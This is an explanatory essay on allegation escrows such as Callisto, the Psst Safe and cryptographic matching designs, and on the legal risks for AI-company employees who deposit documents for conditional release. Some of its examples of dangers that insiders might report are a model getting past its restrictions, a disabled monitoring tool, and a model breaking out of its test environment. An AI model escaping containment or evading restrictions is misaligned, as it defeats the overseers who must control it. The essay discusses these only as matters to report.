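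With an escrow, nobody has to come forward first. Depositors don't know whether other complaints are already waiting, but they know theirs will not go forward alone. Escrow also makes the complaints more credible. After a public accusation, investigators have to consider whether later accusers are copying it or have reinterpreted old memories because of it. People who deposit sealed complaints can't have read each other's, so if two of them describe the same behaviour, the similarity is good evidence, provided they have not colluded.

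The main drawback is that some complaints never leave the escrow. Ayres and Unkovic point out that a person who would have complained openly may deposit a complaint instead, and if no match arrives, the authorities never learn of it. Someone who has harmed only one person is therefore safer when an escrow exists, so Ayres and Unkovic want depositors to keep the right to complain directly at any time.

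An invented example shows when the gain outweighs the loss. Suppose each person who knows about a wrong has a 10% chance of reporting it openly. After an escrow opens, each has a 4% chance of reporting openly and a 30% chance of depositing a report that needs one match. Suppose also that they decide independently. The chances that the authorities hear about the wrong are then as follows.

| People who know | Without the escrow | With the escrow |
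|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 27% | 32% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 91% |

With these numbers, the escrow does harm when only one or two people know and helps when three or more do. The crossover point depends on how many open reports the escrow displaces, and if it displaced none, it could only help.

Ayres and Unkovic reach a similar conclusion without numbers. They expect allegation escrows to be most valuable where people underreport real wrongs and more than one person is likely to know about them. They consider harassment at universities a particularly strong case and suggest that escrows could also complement existing protections for people who report corporate or government misconduct.

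Holding reports until others come forward may help less with corporate misconduct than with harassment. The victims of a serial harasser often don't know each other, and each has experienced a separate event. A company's decision to skip a safety test is one event, and the people who know about it may work in the same room. They could ask each other about it, so an escrow helps only if asking is risky. Their reports also corroborate each other less strongly, since they may all be based on the same memo or rumour.

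An escrow can attract many deposits and still produce few matches. Nebraska once let people in lawsuits deposit settlement offers that a mediator would reveal only if both sides' offers were compatible. Ayres and Unkovic found that litigants deposited 252 offers but settled only one case this way, apparently because the other side usually made no offer. A similar system for graduating students at Yale did much better in 2004, when 773 people named 5,143 "crushes" and the escrow matched 856 couples. But those students named people they knew on a small campus, and many used the system at the same time.

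### Callisto

The best-known allegation escrow is Callisto, a non-profit service for students who have experienced sexual assault. Its original version, Callisto Campus, let a student write a dated record, send it to their university, or seal it until another student named the same person. Callisto then sent both reports to the university.

Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, describe Callisto, a service deployed at 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. They report that assault survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times more likely to report the assault than those who did not, and that Callisto cut the average delay before reporting from 11 months to 4. They consider these results a very strong case for allegation escrows.

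The figures probably overstate the effect. The first comes from Callisto's own research, as The Torch (2017) notes, and compares people who chose to visit the site with people who did not. People who have already decided to report have more reason to visit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 survivors would report in any case, and 50 of those 100 visit the site, along with 120 of the other 900. Of the 170 visitors, 29% report, compared with 6% of the 830 who don't visit. Visitors are then about five times as likely to report, even though the site has had no effect.

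Even if the whole difference were real, the escrow would not account for all of it. Visitors could also record what had happened and report it online without waiting for a match, and either feature might have encouraged them.

The comparison of delays has a similar weakness. New York State Health Foundation's *Callisto*, a page about a 2016 grant, gives 11 months as the average wait among college survivors who report, not the average on Callisto's campuses before the service arrived. The Skoll Foundation, a charity that has supported Callisto, likewise says Callisto's users report three times faster than the national average. So the claimed reduction seems to compare Callisto's users with survivors in general, and people who report quickly may be more likely to use such a site.

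The Skoll Foundation also says that reports rose by 200–400% on partner campuses after they adopted Callisto. Comparing reports over time is more informative because it doesn't depend on who visited the site. But it also requires data from similar campuses without Callisto, especially because the #MeToo movement was encouraging people to come forward in those years.

The share of deposits that find a match measures the escrow more directly. In its report on the 2017–18 school year, Callisto said that 10% of the records placed in its matching system since 2015 had matched, as had 15% of those entered that year. Callisto also reported that 15% of entries matched in a two-year pilot of a later version. Most depositors were still waiting for a match when Callisto counted, though some may have matched later.

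Callisto ended its partnerships with universities in 2019 because it thought survivors deserved more than existing systems could offer, according to its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. It now serves students directly through Callisto Vault, which connects people harmed by the same person whether or not they decide to report. The CU Independent (2023) reported that the Vault opened to students across the United States on 16 October 2023.

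One student deposited a name after that launch and had a match within months. In a statement published by Callisto, the student recalls being paralysed by the idea of reporting, but also thinking that they would do it "in a heartbeat" if the same person had harmed others. The person had harmed several other students, none of whom knew about the rest. The students brought a joint complaint to the university, with a lawyer Callisto provided. The account describes the two kinds of hesitation that Ayres and Unkovic had in mind, though it is only one case and Callisto published it to raise money.

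Callisto needed the money because it had just announced, apparently in autumn 2024, that it would probably have to close. It seems to have survived, since West Virginia University's *Callisto* page offers the Vault to staff and students under a student government resolution numbered 2025. If Callisto had closed, the reports still waiting for a match would not have been released. An allegation escrow is especially exposed to this risk because the matching report may arrive years after the first.

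### Matching reports that nobody can read

A single escrow agent can also be bribed, hacked or pressured. An employee may reasonably doubt that a company's own ombuds office would keep a complaint against its chief executive confidential. Arun and colleagues therefore designed Secure Allegation Escrows (SAE), in which several independent agents hold reports jointly. The system uses threshold sharing, so a majority of the agents must cooperate to open a report or identify its author.

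Employees register before they have anything to report. A trusted body, such as the employer, confirms who they are. Each employee's computer then creates a batch of single-use keys, or tickets, each good for filing one report. It splits each ticket among the agents, who jointly stamp it without seeing the whole ticket, and only the employee receives the complete stamp. The agents also compute a scrambled version of each ticket and store it beside the employee's name. Anyone who registered only after an incident would attract suspicion, so Arun and colleagues suggest that companies register all staff on the day they join.

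To file a report, the employee sends the agents a stamped ticket through an anonymous connection. The stamp proves that a registered person is filing, but a minority of the agents cannot work out who, even together. The report's text is encrypted, and each agent gets one share of the key. The employee also picks a label from a list to show the accused party and the type and seriousness of the offence, and sets a threshold for the total number of matching reports.

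The agents then have to find matching labels without reading them. The employee's computer turns the label into a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, and splits the hash among the agents. An agent with the whole hash could guess a label, such as a particular executive and "fraud", compute its hash and see whether it matched. Together, the agents convert the split hash into a code, using a secret key that is also split among them. Identical labels produce identical codes, so the agents can find matches by comparing codes. No minority of the agents can produce the code for a guessed label.

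When enough reports match, the agents combine their shares to decrypt the texts. They also recompute the scrambled version of each ticket to look up the name stored beside it. A designated authority, such as a regulator, receives the reports and the real names of the people who filed them.

### A threshold for each reporter

In SAE, each reporter chooses their own threshold. Two reports may be enough for someone accusing a coworker, but Arun and colleagues argue that someone accusing an employer may be hardly any safer with one or two others than alone. They suggest that thresholds of 50, 500 or even 5,000 might suit some cases.

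The agents release a group of matching reports only if the group is large enough to meet the threshold of everyone in it. Arun and colleagues give an example with three matching reports whose thresholds are 2, 3 and 5. The agents release nothing, because three reports are too few for the person who asked for five, and without that person's report only two remain, which is too few for the person who asked for three. If another matching report arrives with a threshold of 3, the agents release the three reports with thresholds 2, 3 and 3. They keep the report with a threshold of 5 sealed until a fifth report arrives.

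The agents sort reports by how many more matches they need and compare only those that need the same number. At first, the report with threshold 2 needs one more match, the report with threshold 3 needs two, and the report with threshold 5 needs four, so the agents compare none of them. The new report also needs two, so the agents compare it with the other report with threshold 3. These two match, and each now needs only one more, so the agents compare them with the report with threshold 2. All three match, and the agents release them.

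This roundabout procedure protects against probing. In any allegation escrow, an accused person can file a fake report about themselves to find out about real ones. If the agents compared all reports with each other, the prober could set a threshold of 5,000 matching reports, bribe one agent to reveal what the fake report had matched, and never risk exposure. Under the SAE rules, the agents compare a fake report only with reports it would be released alongside, so a match would also send the prober's real name to the authority.

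SAE requires real names largely for this reason. Arun and colleagues assume that a prober fears the law or public opinion, and they suggest making fake reports a crime. These measures may deter an individual harasser, but a company could ask a loyal manager to file a true but minor report under the right label. If the report matched, the manager would look like an honest employee with a modest concern. The names of the genuine reporters would still go only to the authority, but the company might learn that a group had come forward before the group was ready for it to know.

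A high threshold also makes release less likely. Suppose that ten people know of a danger and each has a 30% chance of depositing a report. If they all set a threshold of two reports, including their own, the chance of release is 85%, but if they all set it at five, the chance is only 15%. A threshold of 50 could be met only if far more people knew.

Arun and colleagues proved that the design is secure as long as an attacker controls only a minority of the agents. They also built a prototype and found it fast enough for an allegation escrow's usual workload. Adding a report takes the same amount of computation however many reports the system already holds. In WhoToo, an earlier design by other researchers, the computation grows with the number of reports, so an attacker could slow the system to a halt by filing junk reports.

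The speed slightly reduces secrecy, because agents sometimes learn that two sealed reports match before either is due for release. They cannot tell from the match whom the reports accuse.

### The Psst Safe

Psst, a non-profit organisation that supports whistleblowers, runs an escrow called the Safe for people in technology companies and government, which opened on 20 January 2025. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025), its co-founder Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer, described three people at Meta who each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Two were working with different journalists and one with a civil society group, and the story never came out. Gibson wanted such people to be able to find each other. The aim is both to give them safety in numbers and to combine pieces of information that are useless separately but may together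 make a case.

The Safe accepts only text, which, according to the journalist Victoria Turk, makes it harder for an organisation to trace a leak. A whistleblower can therefore describe a concern without copying any files. The text is less persuasive than the documents would be, but much less dangerous if stolen. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, says in its profile *Psst* that the Safe does not accept document dumps and that Psst may not be the best fit for cases involving classified information.

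According to Psst, depositors can ask for free legal advice immediately, wait for a match, or store a private, dated record for possible use later. Those who want to hear from a lawyer can stay anonymous by giving an email address that doesn't identify them.

Psst's lawyers do the matching by hand. Depositors label their text with the organisation, the department and the type of concern, and the lawyers look for similar labels. If two seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both texts to check, then contacts each depositor separately and in confidence. Neither learns who the other is unless they later decide to work together, and nothing goes to a regulator or journalist unless the depositor agrees. A mistaken match is therefore much less harmful than in SAE, where it would send people's names to an authority.

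The depositor has to trust Psst in return. Its legal team holds the key to every deposit that is waiting for a match, and an opponent could sue to get it, as TIME noted when the Safe opened. The labels on deposits are another weakness. Psst leaves the company name and area of work unencrypted for its lawyers, according to the same page that says an intruder in its database would find only "garbled code". Unless Psst stores these labels somewhere else, an intruder could learn that somebody in a particular part of a company had made a deposit, which in a team of six might be enough to prompt a search for the depositor.

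A manager could also exploit matching by depositing a plausible but invented concern and asking to wait for a match. If a lawyer calls about one, the manager learns that at least one colleague has written to Psst, even though the lawyer never names anyone. The lawyers might notice that the manager's report lacked detail, but they could miss a careful fake.

Psst has published few usage figures. Gibson told GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* that Psst had received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits from 55 people in a test version of the Safe. She said the matching system had found at least one employee whose concerns resembled a colleague's, but she could not give details. Most people had wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately, and Gibson said Psst needed to make the matching option better known.

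One match is too little to show whether the method works. Fifty-five people are spread thinly across the technology industry and the US government, and most of them may not have been interested in waiting. An escrow needs many users before it is much use to any of them, and people have little reason to wait in one that has few. Competing escrows make this worse, because two witnesses who each choose at random between two services will pick different ones half the time.

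The results Psst can cite have come mainly from its lawyers. It helped Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, find a lawyer for a lawsuit accusing Meta of ignoring serious security flaws. In its first case, it represented a group of former Microsoft employees who revealed that the company was pitching its AI to oil producers. Gibson told TIME that Microsoft could not immediately tell which of them had provided the information, so it could not go after one person. That supports the idea of reporting as a group, but the case began before the Safe opened, so the matching system cannot have brought the group together.

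### What Harvard built for Psst

In 2025 Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on a system that would match reports without lawyers. Nora Trapp, an engineer at the lab, describes its main part, the Rendezvous Protocol. The reporter's own device encrypts the report so that only a chosen recipient, such as Psst or a journalist, can read it. The device then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. When enough reports with the same company and issue label have arrived, each server sends its fragments to the recipient, who puts them together and decrypts the reports.

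In the Rendezvous Protocol, the recipient has the key to a report but cannot get the encrypted text until enough servers agree that there is a match. If those servers conspire, they can rebuild the encrypted text but cannot read it without the recipient's key. In SAE, a majority of the agents can read everything without anyone else's help. But SAE lets each reporter choose a threshold, whereas in the Rendezvous Protocol the recipient chooses it.

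The lab also built prototypes that let people prove they work for an organisation without giving their names.

Trapp and colleagues explored secure hardware as another way to keep people from reading the reports. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner cannot read. Reporters can also verify which program is running, using proof from the hardware, before they send anything. The matching program could compare the full reports there and reveal only the matches. Reporters would have to trust the manufacturer, and some manufacturers' secure hardware has had security flaws. The lab suggests combining hardware from several manufacturers with the Rendezvous Protocol, so that one flaw would not expose everything.

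Almost none of this appears to be in use. The Applied Social Media Lab describes its implementation of the Rendezvous Protocol as a prototype, and the lab only explored the secure hardware. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported in August 2025 that Psst staff were matching deposits themselves while the organisation developed an algorithm. In early December 2026, Psst was still promising encrypted pattern recognition in "upcoming versions" on its *Safe* page. People who use the Safe today rely on the honesty and legal resources of a small organisation rather than on split-key cryptography.

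### Would it suit an AI company?

Staff at AI companies seem to have the problem that allegation escrows are meant to solve. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a study which found that fear of reputational damage keeps AI workers from raising safety concerns. They may also be unusually unsure whether a concern is justified. According to AIWI, almost everything that worries people in AI is legal, because so little of AI is regulated. An engineer who thinks a test was too easy has no rule to check the test against, so knowing that a colleague thought the same would help.

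On the other hand, many AI insiders already speak without an escrow. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. If some of those people had instead placed their concerns in escrow and waited for others to come forward, the public might have heard less.

How well an escrow works depends largely on how many people know about the danger. If a company routinely shortens its safety tests before a launch, dozens of people may notice, and each launch will add new witnesses. Ayres and Unkovic designed the escrow for a similar case, that of the serial offender. Only two or three people may know about a flaw in a single unreleased model, and they can probably guess who else would have reported it. Jones also notes that technology companies increasingly divide up information so that no one employee sees the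 whole picture.

When information is divided among employees, combining what they know is more valuable, but their reports are harder to match. Suppose one engineer knows a model can get past its restrictions, while another, in a different department, knows the company has switched off a monitoring tool. Together, these facts point to a serious danger. But the engineers might label their reports "AI safety" and "security", and neither would have reason to mention the other's subject. Psst's lawyers might notice that both reports concern the same company, whereas a program that requires identical labels would not match them.

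Labels work well for harassment because two victims of the same person will usually give the same name. An AI danger has no such name, so two people who know of the same flaw may label it differently. If 60% of those who knew of it would file it under "AI safety" and 40% under "security", two of them would choose the same label only 52% of the time. Broader labels would catch more true matches, but also more false ones. At a large AI company, "AI safety" could cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, a rigged test and a plan to cut the safety team. SAE and the Rendezvous Protocol release reports based on the label alone, so a false match could expose two people who can't support each other's claims.

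Secure hardware might eventually ease this problem. Gibson told TIME that she had sketched a version of the Safe in which a closed language model would compare the reports themselves and show them to a lawyer only if they matched. Such a model could match two reports that describe the same flaw under different labels. But it could also make mistakes that depositors could not check, and reporters might hesitate to trust an AI model with a complaint about an AI company.

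Time is the hardest constraint on holding a report until another arrives. If further reports of the same danger arrive about once every six months on average, the chance of receiving one is about 86% within a year but only about 7% within two weeks. A year's wait may be acceptable for a complaint about how managers treat safety staff. Waiting that long would have been useless for someone at OpenAI who foresaw that a model under test might break out and reach Hugging Face's systems, because the warning was most useful before the test began.

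Psst does not require anyone to wait for a match. It says it aims to answer requests for legal help within three business days, and it gives a direct contact for more urgent cases. But reporters have to recognise that a concern is urgent before they use that contact, and people use escrows partly because they are unsure. A deposit could carry a deadline, after which the agent would ask whether the reporter wanted to go ahead alone. Ayres and Unkovic favour designs that help people turn a sealed complaint into an open one, but Psst does not list a deadline among its options, so a depositor who asks to wait for a match has to remember to reconsider.

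## Is it lawful to deposit company material and make its release conditional?

Depositing company material and making its release conditional can involve three separate acts: taking the material, handing it to a holder, and threatening to release it. US courts have sometimes protected employees who took documents to prove a legal claim. Federal law protects some disclosures to lawyers and officials, but not to friends or journalists. The threat carries the greatest legal risk because it can amount to extortion or coercion even when the documents are genuine and the danger they describe is real. No court appears to have ruled on an insurance file made by an employee of an AI company, so the law has to be inferred from cases about other workplaces.

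### Taking the material

Technology companies usually forbid staff to copy confidential files for private use, and can normally fire anyone who does. Discrimination lawsuits produced the main US cases on whether a company can still fire someone who had a good reason for copying.

Kathleen Niswander, a claims manager at the Cincinnati Insurance Company, joined a class action accusing it of discriminating against women. During the lawsuit the company asked the plaintiffs for documents, so her lawyers asked her to send anything relevant. She also sent them confidential claim files unrelated to the dispute. The lawyers passed the documents on to the company, which fired her in December 2005, according to Judge Gilman's opinion for the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court. She sued for retaliation and lost.

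The judges asked whether she had acted reasonably. Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case* (2008) lists the six factors they weighed: how she got the documents, whom she gave them to, what was in them, why she handed them over, what the company's privacy policy covered, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy. Only the first two arguably favoured her. Giving the files only to her own lawyers was not enough, because the files proved nothing about discrimination.

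Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive, did much better in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010). She had copied company documents for her discrimination claim, and her lawyer used one while questioning a witness under oath before the trial. The company fired her. A jury found that it fired her because her lawyer had used the document, and awarded her more than $10 million including legal fees, according to the law firm Cole Schotz. An appeals court reversed the verdict, fearing that employees would start going through their employers' files, but the New Jersey Supreme Court restored it.

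That court listed seven factors. According to Whistleblowers Blog's *New Jersey Supreme Court Answers a Document Dilemma*, the employee's position is stronger if she came across the document in her normal work, and if she shared it only with a lawyer to assess or pursue a claim. Sharing it with anyone else outside the company counts against her. The judges also considered whether she needed a copy or could have described the document and let her lawyer request it. They concluded that Curtiss-Wright could have fired Quinlan for taking the documents, but not for using them in her claim. Fisher Phillips' *When Is It Okay for an Employee to Steal Trade Secrets* quotes a dissent by Justice Albin, who called this a "hair-splitting distinction" and warned that theft "may actually pay".

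In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court made clear that Quinlan's victory did not protect employees from prosecution. Saavedra, a school board clerk, had sued her employer for discrimination and retaliation. Prosecutors said she had taken 367 confidential student records, 69 of them originals. They included a bank statement and a psychiatrist's appointment list with students' names. Her lawyer gave copies to the board's lawyers during the lawsuit, and the board went to the county prosecutor. A grand jury indicted her for official misconduct and theft.

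The court let the prosecution proceed, since Quinlan's case had concerned only when an employer may fire someone. It did not decide whether Saavedra was guilty, and she could still argue at trial that she had a "claim of right", an honest belief that the law entitled her to take the records. Albin dissented again, this time in the employee's favour, because the grand jury had not heard why she took the records.

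Most of these factors would weigh against an insurance file. An engineer who saved a memo received in the course of work would have one factor in their favor, but giving a copy to a friend would hurt their case. Copying a whole folder in case something in it proved useful would resemble what Niswander did. The engineer might also lack a legal claim for the documents to support. The court in Quinlan's case treated the purpose of the state's anti-discrimination law as a separate factor, and a judge might or might not give a whistleblower statute the same weight.

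Criminal charges are less likely if the engineer was entitled to open the files; borrowing a colleague's login is much riskier. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing data they are allowed to access. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and most whistleblowers don't intend that.

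The European Union has a clearer rule. Article 21 of its whistleblower directive (2019/1937) frees people from liability for how they acquired the information they report, unless acquiring it was a "self-standing criminal offence" such as hacking or trespass. The directive's preamble extends this to employees who copy documents in breach of their contracts. The directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as financial services, product safety and data protection. Employment discrimination is not listed, so Article 21 would not have helped someone in Niswander's or Quinlan's position.

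But Article 21 covers information that the person reports or publicly discloses. If the trigger never occurs and the file stays sealed, there is no report to justify the copying. The person must also have reasonable grounds to think that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal a breach of the law, so the article gives little protection for copying in bulk.

### Handing it to a holder

The most relevant US statute is 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016. It protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also covers disclosure in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. Someone who sues over retaliation for such a report may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in court under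 seal.

Suppose an engineer gives a lawyer a memo and asks whether the company has broken the law and how to report it. That disclosure fits the statute well. Now suppose the engineer tells the lawyer to keep the memo in a safe and send it to a newspaper if the company fires the engineer. The purpose is partly self-protection, and the final recipient is not an official. The engineer could argue that the lawyer was still investigating a suspected violation, and the statute sets no deadline for reporting it. The company would reply that a disclosure made as insurance is not made "solely" to report anything, which is probably the stronger argument.

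The employee's purpose mattered in Unum Group v. Loftus (2016), an early case on this immunity. Timothy Loftus, a manager at an insurance company, took boxes of documents and gave them to his lawyer. When Unum sued, he invoked the immunity and asked a federal judge in Massachusetts to dismiss the case. The judge refused, partly because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or whether Loftus planned to use them for anything besides investigating a violation. The judge also ordered him and his lawyer to give up the documents while the case continued. If a reporter's instructions to a lawyer mention being fired and the press, they would give the company evidence about how the reporter planned to use the documents.

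The statute's list of recipients does not include friends, journalists, charities or foreign regulators. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models sold in the EU, is excluded because it is not a "Federal, State, or local" government body. The statute does allow people to reach an official "directly or indirectly", so a whistleblower might describe a friend as a messenger to the state attorney general. That could work if the friend delivers the file promptly. It is much harder to defend if delivery depends on an event that may never happen, because until then nobody has disclosed anything to an official.

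A reporter who uses encryption can also argue that no disclosure has taken place, because a friend who holds only ciphertext, or a single share of a split key, learns nothing about the secret. This argument is plausible but apparently untested. It doesn't excuse copying the file in the first place, or help if a contract bars staff from moving company data to outside storage in any form.

Even a deposit that meets the conditions of § 1833(b) is only partly protected. The immunity covers only trade-secret law, so the company can still sue for breach of contract, although a judge may refuse to enforce a contract that would prevent someone from reporting a crime. The immunity also requires a suspected violation of law, and many of the dangers that worry AI staff involve no violation of law. The company can also sue the holder for accepting trade secrets while knowing that the giver had a duty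 to keep them confidential.

### What a court can make the holder produce

A lawyer is the safest holder, but attorney–client privilege does not protect everything a lawyer holds. It covers what a client tells a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice, so a reporter's own account, written for the lawyer, should be safe from a subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence). Documents that already existed, such as a copied memo, do not become privileged just because a lawyer has them. In Fisher v. United States (1976), taxpayers under investigation had passed their accountants' papers to their lawyers, and the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had to produce whatever the government could have obtained from the clients themselves.

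The privilege also ends when a client uses the lawyer's help to commit a crime. If a judge decides that telling the company "retaliate and this comes out" was extortion, the company or a prosecutor may be able to obtain the conversations in which the reporter and the lawyer planned it.

No federal statute protects journalists who refuse to reveal their sources. In Branzburg v. Hayes (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury, and in 2005 Judith Miller of the New York Times spent 85 days in jail for refusing to name a source. Most states have shield laws. California's, which is part of its constitution, prevents judges from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to reveal sources or unpublished material. An AI company suing in a California court would find it hard to get a file from a newspaper, but a federal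 prosecutor could get it more easily.

A charity has no special privilege. It could try to keep depositors' names secret by relying on NAACP v. Alabama (1958), in which the Supreme Court let a civil rights group withhold its membership list from a hostile state. That argument is weaker for documents that belong to someone else. A depositor who asks Psst's lawyers for advice probably has a good claim to privilege, but one who only wants to store a dated record has a weaker claim.

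Splitting the key doesn't protect it from a subpoena, since a judge can order each holder to produce a share. The Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination might let the reporter refuse to reveal a memorised passphrase, though courts disagree. A friend cannot invoke that right on the reporter's behalf. Holders abroad are harder to compel, but if the reporter is in the United States, the judge can order the reporter to get the material back.

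A dead-man switch makes it harder to obey a court order against further disclosure. The reporter has to keep checking in to stop the switch from releasing the file, and the judge may treat a missed check-in as contempt of court, whereas a lawyer who holds the file can comply by doing nothing. Destroying the key to prevent the release is also risky, because people involved in a lawsuit have to preserve evidence.

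### Threatening release

A reporter who makes a deposit without telling the employer has not threatened anyone. The legal problem begins when the reporter announces the deposit, which is necessary for it to deter the employer.

Federal extortion law mainly covers threats or demands made to get something of value. 18 U.S.C. § 875(d) makes it a crime to send across state lines a threat to injure someone's reputation, with the intent to extort money or another "thing of value". The blackmail statute, § 873, applies to anyone who demands money or another valuable thing in return for not reporting a federal crime. Under the Hobbs Act, a threat is extortion only if the person making it obtains property.

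The Supreme Court read that last requirement strictly in Sekhar v. United States (2013). Giridhar Sekhar, an investment manager, had threatened to expose a government lawyer's alleged affair unless the lawyer recommended his fund. The court overturned his conviction under the Hobbs Act because a recommendation is not property that one person can obtain from another. A reporter could argue that being left alone is not property either. But a prosecutor could call continued employment a "thing of value" under § 875(d), since a job comes with a salary.

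State coercion laws can go further because they don't always require a demand for property. In New York, a person commits coercion by making someone refrain from something they have a legal right to do, for fear that the person will expose a secret that would bring hatred, contempt or ridicule on somebody. A whistleblower who threatens to release material if the company retaliates comes close to doing this.

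If a statute forbids the company to fire someone for a safety report, the reporter's best defence is that they are asking the company only to obey the law. United States v. Jackson (1999) gives this some support. Autumn Jackson had demanded $40 million from the entertainer Bill Cosby and threatened to sell the story that he was her father. A federal appeals court upheld her conviction, but explained that a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful under § 875(d) only if it has no connection to a plausible claim of right. For example, a customer may lawfully threaten to take a complaint about a faulty product to a television programme.

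New York's whistleblower statute also helps. It protects an employee who "discloses, or threatens to disclose" to a supervisor or a public body a violation or a substantial and specific danger. New Jersey similarly protects employees who disclose or threaten to disclose violations of law.

The best argument on the other side draws on *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984), in which the legal scholar James Lindgren asked why it can be a crime to threaten to do something one is free to do, in order to get something one is free to request. He answered that blackmailers bargain with leverage that belongs to other people. If a sealed file shows that a model is dangerous, the public and the regulator have the strongest interest in knowing, so a reporter who promises silence in return for decent treatment is trading away their interest for a private benefit.

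The company can also say that it never planned to retaliate illegally. Most US employers can fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and "fire me and this comes out" applies to lawful firings too. Making such a threat is particularly risky in California, where many AI companies are based. The state's extortion law covers threats to expose a secret, and its courts have long refused to excuse creditors who threaten prosecution to collect a debt, even a genuine one. In Flatley v. Mauro (2006), the state's supreme court treated a lawyer's letter as extortion because it demanded a large settlement and threatened to publicise a rape accusation.

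The outcome probably depends on the words the reporter chooses. These examples run from the safest to the most dangerous.

| What the reporter tells the employer | How the law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "I have reported this to the attorney general." | No threat or demand. Whistleblower law may protect the report |
| "Fix this or I will report it to the attorney general." | A threat, but about the wrong itself. New York's statute protects it if the danger qualifies |
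| "If you punish me for reporting, these documents go to the press." | Uncertain. The demand may be lawful, but the press is not a protected recipient |
| "Keep me on, whatever happens, or these documents go to the press." | Close to coercion, and perhaps extortion |
| "Pay me, or these documents go to the press." | Extortion in most cases, even if the documents are genuine |

The last two are easy to do unintentionally. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in vested OpenAI equity, made no threat of this kind. If he had offered to withhold damaging documents in exchange for keeping the equity, he might have been prosecuted for making that offer, even if he had a good claim to the equity.

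An unconditional report avoids these problems, because an engineer who reports to a regulator and then tells the company has not demanded anything or promised to stay silent. The report's date also helps to prove later that a dismissal was retaliation. The engineer gives up leverage, and the regulator may do nothing. But the leverage was legally weak, and using it could undermine the engineer's other protections, since a threat is evidence that the deposit was not "solely" for reporting.

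### What AI-specific laws add

Three sets of rules, one of them only proposed, deal with people who report dangers at AI companies. None treats a sealed deposit as a protected disclosure.

| | What the report must be about | Who may receive it | A file that is still sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety rules | The attorney general, a federal authority, or people at the company with power to act | Does not count |
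| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | A breach of the Act | The company's reporting channel, an authority or, under some conditions, the public | Does not count, but a later release might |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A violation of law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or superiors at the company | Would not count |

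SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most powerful models. It protects reports of catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. The statute also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by making false statements about its safety practices, even if they don't meet the threshold. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a danger may have no protection under it.

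Internal warnings can qualify for legal protection. Staff at OpenAI had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, but executives put the release schedule first, according to a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 summarised in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). SB 53 would forbid retaliation for such a warning if the employee held a covered job and reasonably believed that the risk was catastrophic. A copy in a friend's safe would add no legal protection, though it might help to prove that the employee gave the warning.

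An older California law comes closer to protecting someone whose report is still sealed. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee because they believe the employee "may disclose" a violation of law to the government. The section might apply if a company learned of a deposit addressed to the attorney general and fired the employee who made it to stop the report. It would not cover a file addressed to a newspaper, or a danger that broke no law. The company would also say it fired the employee for copying the files.

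SB 53 may not last in its present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state AI laws for three years. The final wording would determine how the proposal affects SB 53's employment rules.

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the models from theft. An engineer who suspects that a company skipped a required assessment can therefore report a breach without showing that 50 people might die. The directive does not cover reports of dangers that break no rule.

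The directive also comes close to allowing conditional release. Under Article 15, a person may go public after reporting to an authority that has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They may go public sooner if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, that an authority would probably not act, or that it could not protect them from retaliation. A reporter could therefore report to the authority now and ask a lawyer to publish in three months if the authority has not acted. The trigger would be official inaction, which is easier to establish than retaliation, and the reporter would not be asking the company for anything. Article 15 provides no such basis for a file that opens whenever its owner loses their job. The directive helps people employed in Europe, and it would be unwise for an engineer in San Francisco to rely on it.

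The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would reach further than either. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have never read "substantial and specific danger", a phrase from the law protecting federal employees, as requiring a catastrophe. The employee would only need to reasonably believe the danger exists. A report that a model might break out of its test environment could well meet that standard while falling short of SB 53's. But the bill protects people for giving information to the listed recipients, not for storing it with a friend in case of trouble.

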